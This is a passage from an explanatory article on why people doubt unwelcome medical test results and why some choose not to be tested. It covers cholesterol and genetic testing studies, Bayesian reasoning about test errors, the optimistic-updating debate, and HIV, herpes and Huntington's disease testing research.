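People might react differently to an invented deficiency than to the result of a familiar test, so studies of familiar tests are a useful comparison. Renner lists similar findings for blood pressure (Croyle, 1990) and cholesterol (Croyle, Sun and Louie, 1993). People with an undesirable reading tended to think the test less accurate or the condition less serious. McCaul, Thiesse-Duffy and Wilson found much the same with tests for gum disease, and Cioffi with a hypothetical bacterial condition.

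These studies are loose replications. They test the same idea with other conditions, and at least two came from outside the small group of psychologists who developed the TAA procedure. But nobody appears to have published a large replication of the test-strip experiment with the methods and analysis fixed in advance, a check that psychologists now expect for findings from this period.

When people receive their actual results from familiar tests, researchers also cannot randomly assign who gets bad news, as they can with a false diagnosis. A man with high cholesterol may be older than one with low cholesterol, and may already have heard about cholesterol from a doctor. He can also reasonably doubt a single reading, because cholesterol and blood pressure vary from day to day. Renner's study of cholesterol screening in Berlin found that people devalued a bad first result only when they had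 not expected it.

Real results do let researchers study what happens after people go home. In a 2006 study, Croyle and colleagues asked people who had attended a cholesterol screening to recall their results over the following months. Those who made mistakes tended to remember their cholesterol as lower than it had been. This could be a slower form of defensive processing, since someone who accepted the result at first might later forget how threatening it was.

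Ordinary forgetting can produce some of the same errors. A person who has forgotten her cholesterol number will probably guess something typical. If her result was well above average, that guess will be too low and look like wishful thinking. Comparing people with high and low cholesterol can help show whether forgetting is the whole explanation, because if it is, the low group should overestimate their results about as much as the high group underestimate theirs. Some people may also have changed their diet since the screening and be reporting what they think their cholesterol is now.

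People can also forget more serious results. *Factors Associated With Inaccurate Recall of Inherited Cancer Genetic Test Results* examined people who carried an inherited gene variant that raises the risk of cancer. Of these, 91 recalled their result inaccurately, including 22 who did not remember being tested. The others got details wrong that could affect how they manage their risk.

Defensiveness does not seem to be the main reason people recall their genetic test results inaccurately. The odds of inaccurate recall were more than twice as high among people without a college degree, and they fell by about a third for each additional point on a test of knowledge about hereditary cancer. The odds for people with a variant in a high-risk breast cancer gene such as BRCA1 were less than a fifth of those for people with variants in genes not linked to breast cancer. If people forgot results because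 they were frightening, one might expect carriers of such a well-known and dangerous variant to forget more often.

People who reported more distress about their result also remembered it better. Upsetting news may be easier to remember, but it is equally possible that people who forgot their result had nothing left to be upset about. In that case, forgetting may have protected them. The study included only people who had received bad news, so it cannot show whether they would have remembered good news better.

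## Is the extra skepticism a bias or a reasonable response to surprise?

Most people expect to be healthy, so a bad test result usually surprises them as well as disappointing them, and it is reasonable to check a surprising result. A woman whose bathroom scale reads thirty pounds less than yesterday will step off and try again, even if she would love to have lost the weight. The students who doubted their enzyme test may have been responding to surprise in the same way. Renner raised this objection to the earlier experiments. Participants with good news had presumably expected it and those with bad news had not, so their different reactions could have come from their expectations rather than their wishes.

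### How much a bad result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a standard for reasonable doubt. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A 1 in 100 chance is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

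Suppose that 1 in 100 women have a disease that causes no early symptoms. A test detects 90 percent of cases and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women, so a positive result is ten times as likely in a woman who has the disease as in one who doesn't. Of 10,000 women, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, but so do 891 of the 9,900 healthy women. A positive result therefore raises a woman's chance of having the disease from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and she is still probably healthy.

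A negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, because it occurs in 10 percent of women with the disease and 91 percent of women without it. If a woman takes the test twice and the errors are independent, the ratios multiply.

| Results | Chance of having the disease |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 1% |
| One negative | 0.1% |
| One positive | 9% |
| Two negatives | 0.01% |
| One positive and one negative, in either order | 1.1% |
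| Two positives | 50% |

After a positive result, a second test is very informative because it will move her chance of having the disease either up to 50 percent or down to about 1 percent. After a negative result, even a positive second test would only return her chance to about where it started. If tests take time and money, she can reasonably repeat the test after a bad result and not after a good one. She has used the same rule for both results and her wishes have played no part, though an observer might call this motivated skepticism.

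The calculation assumes independent errors. If something harmless in her blood caused the first positive result, it will probably cause another on the same test, so a second positive would add little evidence. She would do better to ask for a different kind of test.

### Doubting the test as well as the result

A surprising result can also be a reason to trust the test less. Imagine that half of all test kits work as described above and half are faulty, turning positive at random half the time. A working kit gives a positive result to about 10 percent of women, and a faulty one to 50 percent. A woman who tests positive should lower her confidence that her kit works from 50 percent to about 16 percent, while a woman who tests negative should raise hers to about 64 percent. The two women started with the same information and had no preference for either result, but they now disagree sharply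 about the test.

This weakens the original finding by Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle that students who believed they had the deficiency rated the test as less accurate. How much depends on how unlikely the students thought the deficiency was before they saw the strip.

The same reasoning applies to the 1998 experiment in which information about a test's reliability swayed people with bad news but not people with good news. In the disease example, a woman who gets a good result has a 0.1 percent chance of disease if the test works as described and the original 1 percent if it is worthless. She would probably do nothing in either case. After a bad result, her chance is 9 percent if the test works and 1 percent if it is worthless. Someone with limited time might sensibly look into a test's quality only when the result is bad. But if people have been told that a test is unreliable and a researcher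 asks them directly how accurate it was, a good result is no reason to ignore what they were told.

### What would still reveal a bias

To rule out surprise, researchers need good and bad news that are equally expected and equally strong as evidence. Suppose half of all people have a condition, and a test for it is right 90 percent of the time whether or not a person has it. Good and bad results are then equally common, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If people still believe the bad result less, surprise cannot be the reason.

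Belief is a better measure here than retesting, because people may have practical reasons to check one result more than the other. A patient facing an operation has good reason to confirm the diagnosis, even if she thinks it is very likely correct. Renner suggests that people may also check unexpected good news carefully, because they could come to serious harm if the news was wrong and they stopped protecting themselves.

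In 2003, Ditto and colleagues published experiments that examined both how favorable a medical diagnosis was and people's expectations about it. They concluded that motivation and expectation both affect how readily people question a diagnosis. If so, surprise explains only part of the earlier results.

Expectations are hard for an experimenter to control. A student may accept that half of her classmates have a deficiency and still assume she is in the healthy half. Bad news would then surprise her more than good news, even though the experimenter described them as equally likely. Researchers therefore need to ask participants what they expect for themselves.

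### Expected and unexpected cholesterol results

Renner analyzed data from 590 people who attended two cholesterol screenings in Berlin, six months apart. Just before each test, they rated the cholesterol level they expected on a scale from very low to very high. After getting their reading, they rated how likely it was to be false and how likely it was to reflect a temporary fluctuation. Renner combined these two ratings into a score from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the most confidence in the result.

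These volunteers were not especially optimistic. Before the first test, 61 percent expected an elevated reading, and 70 percent turned out to have one. Their average ratings of that first result were:

| | Had expected it | Had not expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Bad news | 5.9 | 5.2 |

Ratings were clearly lower only when the result was both unwelcome and unexpected. People who expected bad news trusted it about as much as others trusted good news, and people trusted unexpected good news nearly as much as expected good news. Perhaps people reject an unwelcome result only when they have some basis for doing so, and having expected a better result is one. This would fit Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. Alternatively, people who predicted a high reading may only have been guessing, in which case a good result did not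 surprise them much.

At the second screening, people could also compare the new reading with the old one. When both readings were good or both were bad, people trusted the second one whether or not they had expected or wanted it. For 111 people, the result had changed from good to bad or from bad to good. Those who got bad news were more doubtful, even if they had expected it, and those who got unexpected good news were about as doubtful. But people who had expected good news and got it trusted the result, even though it contradicted their first test.

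This comes close to the comparison needed to reveal a bias. People who expected a good result and people who expected a bad one both got what they expected, and both results conflicted with the previous reading, but only the people with bad news were doubtful. Renner's explanation is that bad news and surprises both prompt people to examine a result closely, whereas expected good news gives them no reason to. This could be a sensible way to divide attention, but it would still lead people to accept an unreliable result when the news is good.

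There are also less interesting explanations. The 111 people were split into four groups, some of which must have been small. And 43 percent of all participants said they had been eating more healthily since the first test. Someone who had given up butter for six months would have had good reason to believe her cholesterol had fallen.

The same difficulty arises in interpreting what people expected the second time. About 70 percent of those surprised by a bad first result expected a good second one, while most of those surprised by a good first result expected another. People seem to have learned more from good news than from bad. But Renner notes that 42 percent of the people who remained optimistic reported changing their behavior. These people may have expected a better result because they had worked for one.

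### Do people learn less from bad news about their risks?

Psychologists have argued about this difference for more than a decade, mostly using results from the task in which people estimate their own risks, learn the averages for people in similar circumstances, and estimate again. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) gave this task to 19 people, using 80 misfortunes, including Alzheimer's disease and robbery.

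A participant who put her risk of cancer at 40 percent and then learned that the average was 30 percent might lower her estimate to 31. Another who started at 10 percent and saw the same average might raise hers only to 14. The researchers counted the first case as good news and the second as bad news, and 15 of the 19 participants revised their estimates more after good news. For each additional percentage point between the first estimate and the average, people revised by about another 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 after bad. They remembered both kinds of statistic equally well, so they had not simply forgotten the bad news.

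In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that the pattern is a statistical artifact. They used simulations to show how it could arise without optimism, and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments.

One problem is that most misfortunes are rare. If the true risk is 10 percent, a person can overestimate it by up to 90 percentage points but underestimate it by no more than 10. Good news therefore tends to correct bigger mistakes than bad news does, which leaves more room for people to revise their estimates.

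A subtler problem is that people know things about themselves that the average does not reflect. Suppose a woman has never smoked, and people who get a certain disease are half as likely to have never smoked as people who do not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If she thinks the average risk is 40 percent, Bayes' rule puts her own at 25 percent. When she learns the good news that the average is really 30 percent, she correctly lowers her own estimate to about 18 percent.

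Researchers using the 2011 task would have misinterpreted her response. The task compared the average only with her estimate for herself, and 30 percent is higher than 25, so they would have counted the statistic as bad news. Because she lowered her estimate instead of raising it, she would have looked like an optimist who ignores warnings, although she made no mistake.

Sorting the news correctly does not entirely solve the problem. Suppose a second woman who has never smoked first believes that the average risk is 20 percent. She estimates her own risk at about 11 percent and raises it to about 18 percent when she learns the true average. Both women were wrong about the average by 10 points, but the one who got good news changed her estimate of her own risk by 7.4 points, and the one who got bad news changed hers by 6.5. The difference disappears when the likelihood ratio is 1 and reverses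 when it is above 1. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether people think their own risks are lower than average, and by how much.

### The reply

Garrett and Sharot (2017) answered these objections separately in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. Two earlier studies had asked participants about the average person's risk as well as their own, which made it possible to sort the news correctly. The bias remained, apparently because the original method had misclassified few answers.

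They also calculated the likelihood ratios implied by people's answers, using data from *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*. The average was 1.12, not reliably different from 1, and an independent group had obtained 1.55. Shah and colleagues had used ratios averaging 0.70 in the simulation that produced a false optimistic bias. With ratios of 1 or more, an ideal reasoner should not show that bias. The 32 people in the reanalyzed data followed Bayes' rule more closely when the news was good than when it was bad.

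The two sides agree more about rare events than their titles suggest. Garrett and Sharot ran simulations in which imaginary participants made random guesses and then moved a random distance toward the truth. When most of the true figures were low, as in two of the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the simulations always produced a false optimistic bias for misfortunes. The bias disappeared when the true figures centered on 50 percent, and it almost always disappeared when the analysis accounted for the size of the initial errors. The 2011 study found no significant difference in the size of those errors, though with 19 participants it could easily have missed one.

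Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment with everyday events that were neither rare nor nearly certain, such as arguing with a relative in the next month. The 142 participants revised their estimates for unpleasant events by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the averages were 8.7 and 7.8.

The critics predicted that if the pattern for misfortunes comes from their rarity, people should look pessimistic about rare pleasant events. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* reported that Shah and colleagues found this. Garrett and Sharot objected that the statistics for those events were invented, and that some of the events, such as receiving a present, were almost certain to happen over a lifetime, so people who started near 100 percent had little room to become more hopeful.

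Their own experiment addresses rarity but not misclassification. It asked people only about their own chances, so it could have misclassified some of the news, just as the 2011 study could. Its events also had little to do with health. The evidence against misclassification comes from other, smaller studies, so the reply is convincing on each point, but none of the experiments it relies on avoids all the problems. The critics' negative results call for the same caution, because Shah and colleagues wrote that no robust test of optimistic updating existed and that every available analysis had important weaknesses.

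### Later evidence

The dispute is unresolved. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported lopsided revisions even for neutral events, where neither direction is good news. If they were right, the task itself can produce an apparent bias. Garrett and Sharot (2023) found no such effect when they repeated the test with their original design, and they also disputed the 2022 paper's statistical analysis.

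In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (2022), healthy participants revised their estimates for unpleasant events by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad. For pleasant events, the average revision was 7.8 points in both cases. A general preference for good news should have produced larger revisions after good news for both kinds of event, while a statistical artifact of the events' rarity might have made people look pessimistic about the pleasant ones. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, because there was no clear statistical evidence that the pattern differed between pleasant and unpleasant events.

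Recent studies have fixed only some of these problems. The 2025 study *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* divided each revision by the size of the initial error. In the cancer example, the person who moved 9 points out of a possible 10 would score 0.9, and the one who moved 4 out of 20 would score 0.2. This correction prevents large errors from being mistaken for optimism. It does not account for what people know about their own risks, but that matters less when they estimate what will happen to the climate than when they estimate their own chance of cancer. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, also from 2025, still sorted good news from bad by comparing the average with people's estimates for themselves, as the 2011 study had.

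A much larger set of experiments suggests that people do not distort evidence simply because it is happy or sad. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, gave more than 1,500 people news about topics such as cancer survival rates and infant mortality, and they did not favor the good news. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a bias even one-third as large as the one people show about politics or their own image. But much of the news concerned other people, so people may still resist bad news about themselves.

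### Findings that surprise cannot explain

Researchers can also avoid the objection by changing how threatening a result is without changing its probability. Ditto, Jemmott and Darley did this in 1988 and found that students played down a positive result less if they knew of a treatment. Knowing of a treatment does not make the result less surprising or the test more accurate, so this is better evidence of defensiveness than the better-known finding that the students doubted the test.

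Surprise also does not easily explain people's ratings of how serious a condition is, since doubts about the test cannot account for them. Outside health, it does not easily explain the results of Klein and Kunda's trivia game or the election study by Tappin and colleagues, because both studies separated what people wanted from what they expected.

Waiting longer for a test strip to change color, retesting, and rating a bad result as less accurate are weaker evidence of bias, because a person with no preference might do all of these things after an unlikely result. They would be stronger evidence if people kept doubting after repeated bad results, but in Renner's study people with two bad readings in a row generally trusted the second.

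## Why do some people choose not to know?

The people in Renner's study had volunteered to have their cholesterol measured. Other people turn down such tests, so they never get a bad result to doubt. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced only if the results left out the apolipoprotein E gene, because of its association with Alzheimer's disease.

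Medical information avoidance is behavior that prevents or delays getting available but possibly unwanted medical information. A woman who misses a mammogram because she cannot afford the bus fare to the clinic lacks access, so she is not avoiding information. Someone who passes the clinic every day but keeps putting off the appointment may be avoiding it, or may just be busy. Researchers often know only that a person did not come, and have to work out why.

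### How common is avoidance?

Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, combined 92 studies and six sets of survey data covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. Across all conditions, they estimated that 30.3 percent of people avoided medical information or were likely to, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation) of 26.5 to 34.1 percent. Their estimates for five diseases were:

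| Disease | Rate of avoidance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8% to 35.7% |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3% to 34.8% |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6% to 38.9% |
| Huntington's disease | 40.4% | 26.0% to 54.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41.3% | 1.8% to 80.7% |

The order suggests that people are more willing to learn about diseases that doctors can treat. Diabetes is manageable, while Huntington's and Alzheimer's have no cure. But the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain some of the order. The Alzheimer's estimate comes from only three studies with about 250 participants in total, and its interval runs from almost nobody to four people in five.

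The overall rate averages very different measures. Offer and colleagues counted people who refused a test, failed to return for a result or stayed away from doctors, but also people who only said they would rather not know. Stated preferences can be poor predictors of behavior, especially for genetic tests, which more people say they want than eventually take. People may also fail to return for a result for reasons that have nothing to do with fear.

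The studies also varied widely in methods and participants, and their results differed far more than they would by chance. Most were observational, and 82 percent did not use random samples. The 30 percent figure is good evidence that avoidance is common, but a particular clinic cannot use it to predict how many of its patients will avoid health information.

### Giving up money to avoid a test

Researchers can learn more about motives by attaching a price to the choice. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, offered 194 people, mostly college students, blood tests for the two types of herpes simplex virus. Type 1 causes cold sores and type 2 affects the genitals. Participants first saw graphic pictures in which type 2 looked clearly worse.

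The researchers tried to remove every reason for refusing except not wanting the result. Everybody had to have blood drawn, so nobody could avoid the needle by refusing, Ganguly explained in WGBH's *why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014). The blood of those who refused went down the sink in front of them. The results were confidential, and refusing a test meant giving up $10.

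Even so, 6.7 percent of participants gave up the money to avoid the type 1 test and 11.9 percent to avoid the type 2 test. Larger shares gave up $10 to get the tests, 22.7 percent for type 1 and 25.3 percent for type 2.

The published abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* reports that people were three times more likely to avoid the type 2 herpes test than the type 1 test. This comparison comes from the half of the participants who made their testing choices before a separate task with lottery prizes. Among all 194 participants, the ratio was less than two to one, so avoidance of the two tests must have been roughly equal in the half who did the lottery task first. The experiment shows that some people will pay not to know, but it is weaker evidence that they are more willing to pay when the disease is worse.

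The avoiders also gave mixed explanations. Of 25 people who had avoided a test, 15 said on a questionnaire that they would like to know whether they had the virus. They may have misunderstood the choice, or wanted to find out somewhere other than a laboratory with fellow students around. Of the ten who did not want to know, nine said that a positive result would cause them unnecessary stress or anxiety, and five worried that other people would find out.

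In the lottery task, participants could give up 50 cents to learn immediately whether they had won a prize, although learning early could not affect their winnings. 17.5 percent did so for a $10 prize and 42.8 percent for a $100 prize. People seem to want news partly for how it feels to have it, and to want it more when it might be very good.

Ganguly and Tasoff also asked people about testing for two imaginary diseases. Participants feared one much more than the other, rating their fear at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.4, but they were no more likely to avoid the test for it. About 15 percent avoided each test.

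*Information Avoidance and Medical Screening* describes a field experiment in China in which some people, like those in laboratory studies, avoided a diabetes test that was free and no trouble to take. When the researchers raised the price, both low-risk and high-risk people dropped out.

### Paying people to collect their results

Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, paid people to learn their HIV test results. In 2004, nurses in rural Malawi visited people at home and offered them a free HIV test, which 91 percent accepted. The results took two to four months, and people had to collect them from a tent an average of two kilometers away.

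After giving a sample, each person drew a token from a bag. The token entitled them to either nothing or a voucher worth up to $3, which they could exchange for cash only after hearing a result. The average payment was about a day's wage.

Only 34 percent of people who drew no voucher collected their results, and people with a voucher were more than twice as likely to do so. Even the smallest voucher, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, greatly increased collection. Living more than 1.5 kilometers from the tent reduced attendance by 3.8 percentage points.

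Thornton concluded that fear and stigma, "if they exist at all", are easy to overcome with small payments. Someone who dreads an HIV diagnosis would probably not face it for ten cents. Many of the people who did not collect their results may simply have thought it wasn't worth walking several kilometers. When clinics offer rapid tests, almost everybody waits to hear the result. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi* reports that rapid testing at home did more than payments to increase the number of people who learned their status.

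But a small payment could also reduce stigma by giving people an excuse to be seen at the tent. In one district, women without a voucher were less likely to attend than men, but this gap disappeared among people with vouchers. Part of the difference in attendance between people with and without vouchers could also come from disappointment among those who drew a zero. One woman said she had not gone to the tent because "there was nothing for me there".

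About a fifth of the people with vouchers still stayed away. Some may have been avoiding their results, but the tents opened during the planting season in two of the three districts, and others may have been ill or traveling. Thornton found no sign that people who thought they might be infected were less likely to attend, though she doubted their estimates were reliable. People who did have HIV were about 5.5 percentage points less likely to collect their results, but chance could explain the difference.

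Thornton's experiment is a reason to be careful with the estimate that 32 percent of people avoid information about HIV. Some studies behind such figures count everyone who doesn't return for a result, and Thornton's results suggest that many of those people would have returned if they had been offered a small reward or had a shorter walk.

### Living at risk of Huntington's disease

Inconvenience is much less likely to explain why people refuse a test for Huntington's disease. The disease causes involuntary movements, psychiatric problems and impaired thinking. It usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, and people die about 20 years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the altered gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to take a blood test that shows with certainty whether they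 have the altered gene. The laboratory fee is $200 to $300, and the medical and counseling appointments that most centers require perhaps double the cost.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, analyzed a study that followed 1,001 people at risk for Huntington's disease in the United States and Canada for up to ten years. All of them knew about their risk, and none had taken the genetic test when they joined. About 7 percent took it during the study, and only about 5 percent of the participants took it before they had any signs of the disease.

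When they joined the study, participants rated possible reasons for not having been tested. Sixty percent said a preference for living with uncertainty was important, compared with 20 percent for the cost and 8 percent for the time it took. In Canada, where people had less reason to fear losing their insurance, about 7 percent took the test before showing signs of disease, compared with 5 percent in the United States.

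About every nine months, participants estimated their chance of carrying the gene and had a neurological examination. Those with few signs of the disease had an actual chance of about 50 percent, and they estimated it at about 40 percent on average. As the signs became clearer, the actual chance rose toward 100 percent, but the average estimate rose only to just over 50 percent. Among untested people whose signs left the examiner at least 99 percent confident that they had the disease, the average estimate was 52 percent, and 11 percent said there was no chance they carried the gene.

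The examiners did not tell participants their findings, and a person may not notice a slight twitch that a neurologist would recognize. Oster and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated what participants should have believed, and participants' estimates were still too low. Some participants might also have been confused, since the disease affects thinking. But people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be badly impaired, also failed to revise their estimates, and confusion alone should have produced estimates that were too high as well as too low.

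The untested participants also planned their lives as if they were healthy. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire during the study as people who knew they did not. They were also more likely to divorce and to make major changes to their finances and recreation. Untested people behaved almost exactly like those who knew they were safe, although a 50 percent risk might be expected to put their behavior somewhere between the two groups. Even when their signs put the risk above 90 percent, the only hint of a difference was in retirement.

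These comparisons have limits, because nobody randomly assigned people to learn their status. A man already thinking of retiring might take the test to help him decide, in which case the result would not have caused his retirement. Some of the people who were certain they carried the gene knew because they had become ill. Oster and colleagues found similar differences after adjusting for symptom severity, but they could not adjust for everything that leads a person to seek a test.

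An earlier paper, *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012), found that people whose life expectancy is shorter because of the gene complete less education and job training. This is further evidence that the information affects people's plans, even though it cannot lead to a cure.

People were more likely to take the test when new signs appeared, although their prospects of treatment were no better than before. Many took it only after they had accepted that they were ill. In a second group of patients, 75 percent of those who noticed symptoms before being tested went on to take the test. People apparently found the test much more acceptable once they had little hope left.

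### A model of hope and dread

If a person cares only about how things turn out, free and accurate information cannot make her worse off on average, because she can always ignore it. On this view, it is strange that so few people at risk of Huntington's disease take an inexpensive test that could help them decide when to retire or have children.

Some economists explain this by assuming that people also care about how it feels to expect something. Looking forward to a holiday is enjoyable, and waiting for an operation can be worse than having it. They call the value of these feelings anticipatory utility. Oster and colleagues applied a version of this idea that Brunnermeier and Parker proposed in 2005. In this model, a person who has not been tested can believe whatever she likes about her health, but she makes plans that fit her belief. Once she is tested, she has to believe the result.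 She need not choose her belief deliberately, since she can stay hopeful just by ignoring her symptoms.

Imagine a woman with a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene. To her, a healthy life is worth 100 points, an illness she has prepared for is worth 0, and one she has not prepared for is worth −40. If she takes the test, she will make the right plans either way, and her future is worth 50 points on average. If she does not take it, she will assume she is healthy. Her future is then worth either 100 or −40 points, which averages 30. If only the outcome matters, she should take the test.

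Now suppose that looking forward to a life counts half as much as living it. Without the test, she looks forward to a healthy life, which gives her 50 points. With the test, she has an even chance of getting those 50 points or nothing, which averages 25. The test adds 20 points to her future but reduces her hope by 25 points, so she would refuse it even if it were free. The table gives her total for three weights.

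| Weight given to anticipation | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 30 = 30 |
| 0.3 | 15 + 50 = 65 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| 0.5 | 25 + 50 = 75 | 50 + 30 = 80 |

As long as she would otherwise plan for good health, the general rule is:

value of the test = risk × (loss from being unprepared − pleasure of expecting good health) − cost of the test

In the last row of the table, the loss from being unprepared is 40 points and the pleasure of expecting good health is 50, so the value of a free test is 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5. A woman with these values would refuse the test at any level of risk.

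In the middle row, the pleasure is worth only 30 points, so the value of the test rises with the risk. If the time and money the test takes are worth 6 points to her, she will refuse it until her risk reaches 60 percent. This matches the finding that people were more likely to be tested after signs appeared.

The match is not perfect. When the risk is very high, she would stop planning for good health even without a test, so the result would be less useful. If she also loses 40 points by planning for an illness that never comes, the test is most valuable at a risk of about 76 percent and less valuable above that. But in the study, testing was most common among people with unmistakable signs. Oster and colleagues point out that many of these people thought their risk was much lower, so they may have felt they still had something to learn. To explain why people who are sure they are ill also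 get tested, the researchers also had to assume that proof of the disease is valuable in itself, for example in a disability claim.

A model without anticipation does worse because it cannot explain why people were too optimistic. It can only explain why people at 90 percent risk planned for good health if planning for an illness that never comes is at least nine times as bad as failing to plan for one that does. But when Oster and colleagues asked 300 people from the general population whether they would rather retire or have children too early or too late, the answers were fairly evenly divided. However, another model of wishful thinking, by Mayraz, fitted the data almost as well as theirs, so the results are stronger evidence that people value hopeful beliefs than that this particular set of equations is right.

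The idea that people refuse tests to protect their hopes assumes that a bad result would end those hopes, which is not true for everyone. A researcher who had worked on HIV testing in Malawi objected on a World Bank blog that a substantial share of people who learn that they have HIV later say there is no chance they have it. The students who doubted their enzyme tests also avoided accepting a bad result. If people can take a test and still believe what they like, they have less to fear from it, and their hopes are a less convincing explanation for why they refuse. Oster and colleagues suggest that a less accurate test might attract more people because a bad result would leave room for hope.

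### Regret, stigma, mistrust and overload

Dread does not explain all avoidance. Offer and colleagues also examined what kinds of people tend to avoid information. Avoidance had a correlation of 0.00 with how threatened people felt by a disease and only 0.14 with anxiety, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means two things are unrelated.

An average of zero can result from effects in opposite directions, and correlations for perceived threat in individual studies ranged from −0.42 to 0.28. In the model of hope and dread, a higher risk makes the test more valuable to people who mainly care about being prepared and less valuable to people who mainly care about staying hopeful. In a group with equal numbers of each, these effects could cancel out.

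Avoidance correlated most strongly with perceived stigma, at 0.36. Someone who would like to know whether she has HIV may still avoid the clinic because a neighbor could see her there. Privacy should help if stigma is the problem, but some people in the herpes experiment worried about others finding out even after the researchers had promised confidentiality. The correlation is modest, with stigma accounting for about 13 percent of the variation in avoidance, and it comes from only three studies with 1,782 participants.

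People who trusted the medical system less avoided more information, with a correlation of −0.25, but their avoidance may not be defensive. A man who thinks a laboratory mixes up its samples will consider a positive result nearly as likely if he is healthy as if he is ill. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so he sees the test as a waste of time, whatever he hopes it will show. He may be wrong about the laboratory, but that would be a mistaken prior belief rather than a directional motive. The correlation with trust was much stronger in Africa (−0.73) than in North America (−0.20), but the African figure is also the most extreme value in the collection, so it seems to come from a single study.

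Information overload correlated with avoidance (r = 0.26). A woman who has read several contradictory articles about when to start having mammograms might ignore the next one because she no longer expects to learn anything from it. People who felt confident that they could manage their health avoided less (r = −0.28). This confidence is one part of efficacy, the belief that a protective action works and that one can carry it out.

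These correlations cannot show what causes avoidance. People who have avoided medical information for years may feel overwhelmed when they see some, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that there is too much to read than to admit being afraid.

A person may refuse a test because she expects to regret asking for it if the result is bad. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) proposed anticipated regret as an explanation for choosing not to know. Such regret is hard to separate from dread of what the result says about the future, but it also depends on having chosen to find out. If a doctor adds a test to a routine blood sample, the patient has as much to dread as if she had requested it, but less to blame herself for. Comparing routine tests with tests that people have to request could therefore help to distinguish regret from dread, though people might also accept routine tests because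 they take less effort.

Some people may be less worried about the news than about what they would have to do next. *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance* argues that people avoid information that might oblige them to act, partly because it threatens their sense of autonomy. A man might skip a diabetes test because he does not want to be told to change his diet. But if this were the main reason for avoidance, one might expect people to avoid information about diabetes more than information about Huntington's, and the estimates show that they avoid it less.

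These explanations call for different responses. Oster and colleagues expected that making tests cheaper or easier to get would have little effect on people who are protecting their hopes, and that drawing attention to what they could do with a result would help more. In Malawi, a few cents and a shorter walk made a large difference. Both could be true, because the groups seem to have stayed away for different reasons. Most exercises meant to reduce avoidance address people's feelings, so there is no reason to expect them to help someone who can't get to the clinic.

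### Can it be reasonable not to know?

Researchers who do not want to assume that avoiding information is a failure sometimes call it deliberate ignorance. But Offer and colleagues found that only a fifth of the reports they reviewed were purely descriptive, and that the others usually judged avoidance to be bad.

Medical ethics and law recognize a right not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to information about their health but also protects their wish not to be informed. The Huntington's study followed the same principle. Participants gave blood for genetic analysis, but neither they nor the examiners could ever see an individual's result.

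The case for not knowing is strongest when a test result would not lead to useful treatment. In the model of hope and dread, people who refuse the Huntington's test reasonably give up some ability to plan in return for years of feeling better about the future. Oster and colleagues therefore warn against accidentally revealing genetic information to people, since it could leave them worse off.

Refusing a test can also be good medical judgment when the test is unreliable. Scientific American reports that blood tests for herpes can be highly unreliable and describes a patient whose result left her very anxious. According to The Pathologist, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening, concluded that testing people without symptoms for genital herpes does more harm than good, because the tests are sometimes wrong and the infection has no cure. The students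 who gave up $10 to avoid the type 2 test may have been anxious, but their choice was consistent with the panel's advice.

One reply is that avoidance delays treatment. Huntington's has no cure, but doctors can treat diabetes, many cancers and HIV, even though they cannot cure HIV. Avoidance seems to be less common for treatable diseases, but even at the estimated 24 percent for diabetes, many people would go without care that could help them. In the formula, an effective treatment greatly increases the loss from being unprepared. Ignorance would be worth it only if a person valued her peace of mind very highly, and she can keep it only until she becomes ill.

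A second reply is that ignorance can harm other people. Someone who does not know she has HIV or herpes may infect a partner. The model includes only a person's own gains and losses, and Oster and colleagues accept that testing may be best for society even when it is not best for that person.

How much testing protects others depends on what people do with the result. Two months after results became available in Malawi, interviewers gave participants about 30 cents and offered to sell them condoms cheaply. Sexually active people with HIV were about three times as likely to buy condoms if they had learned their result, but they bought only two more on average than those who had not. Learning that they did not have HIV did not lead people to buy more. Thornton concluded that testing everyone at home might not be the best way to prevent infections. However, condom purchases are an imperfect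 measure of safer sex, since some people may have stopped having sex. She saw a stronger case for encouraging people to learn their results when this would lead to treatment or allow doctors to keep a pregnant woman from passing the virus to her baby.

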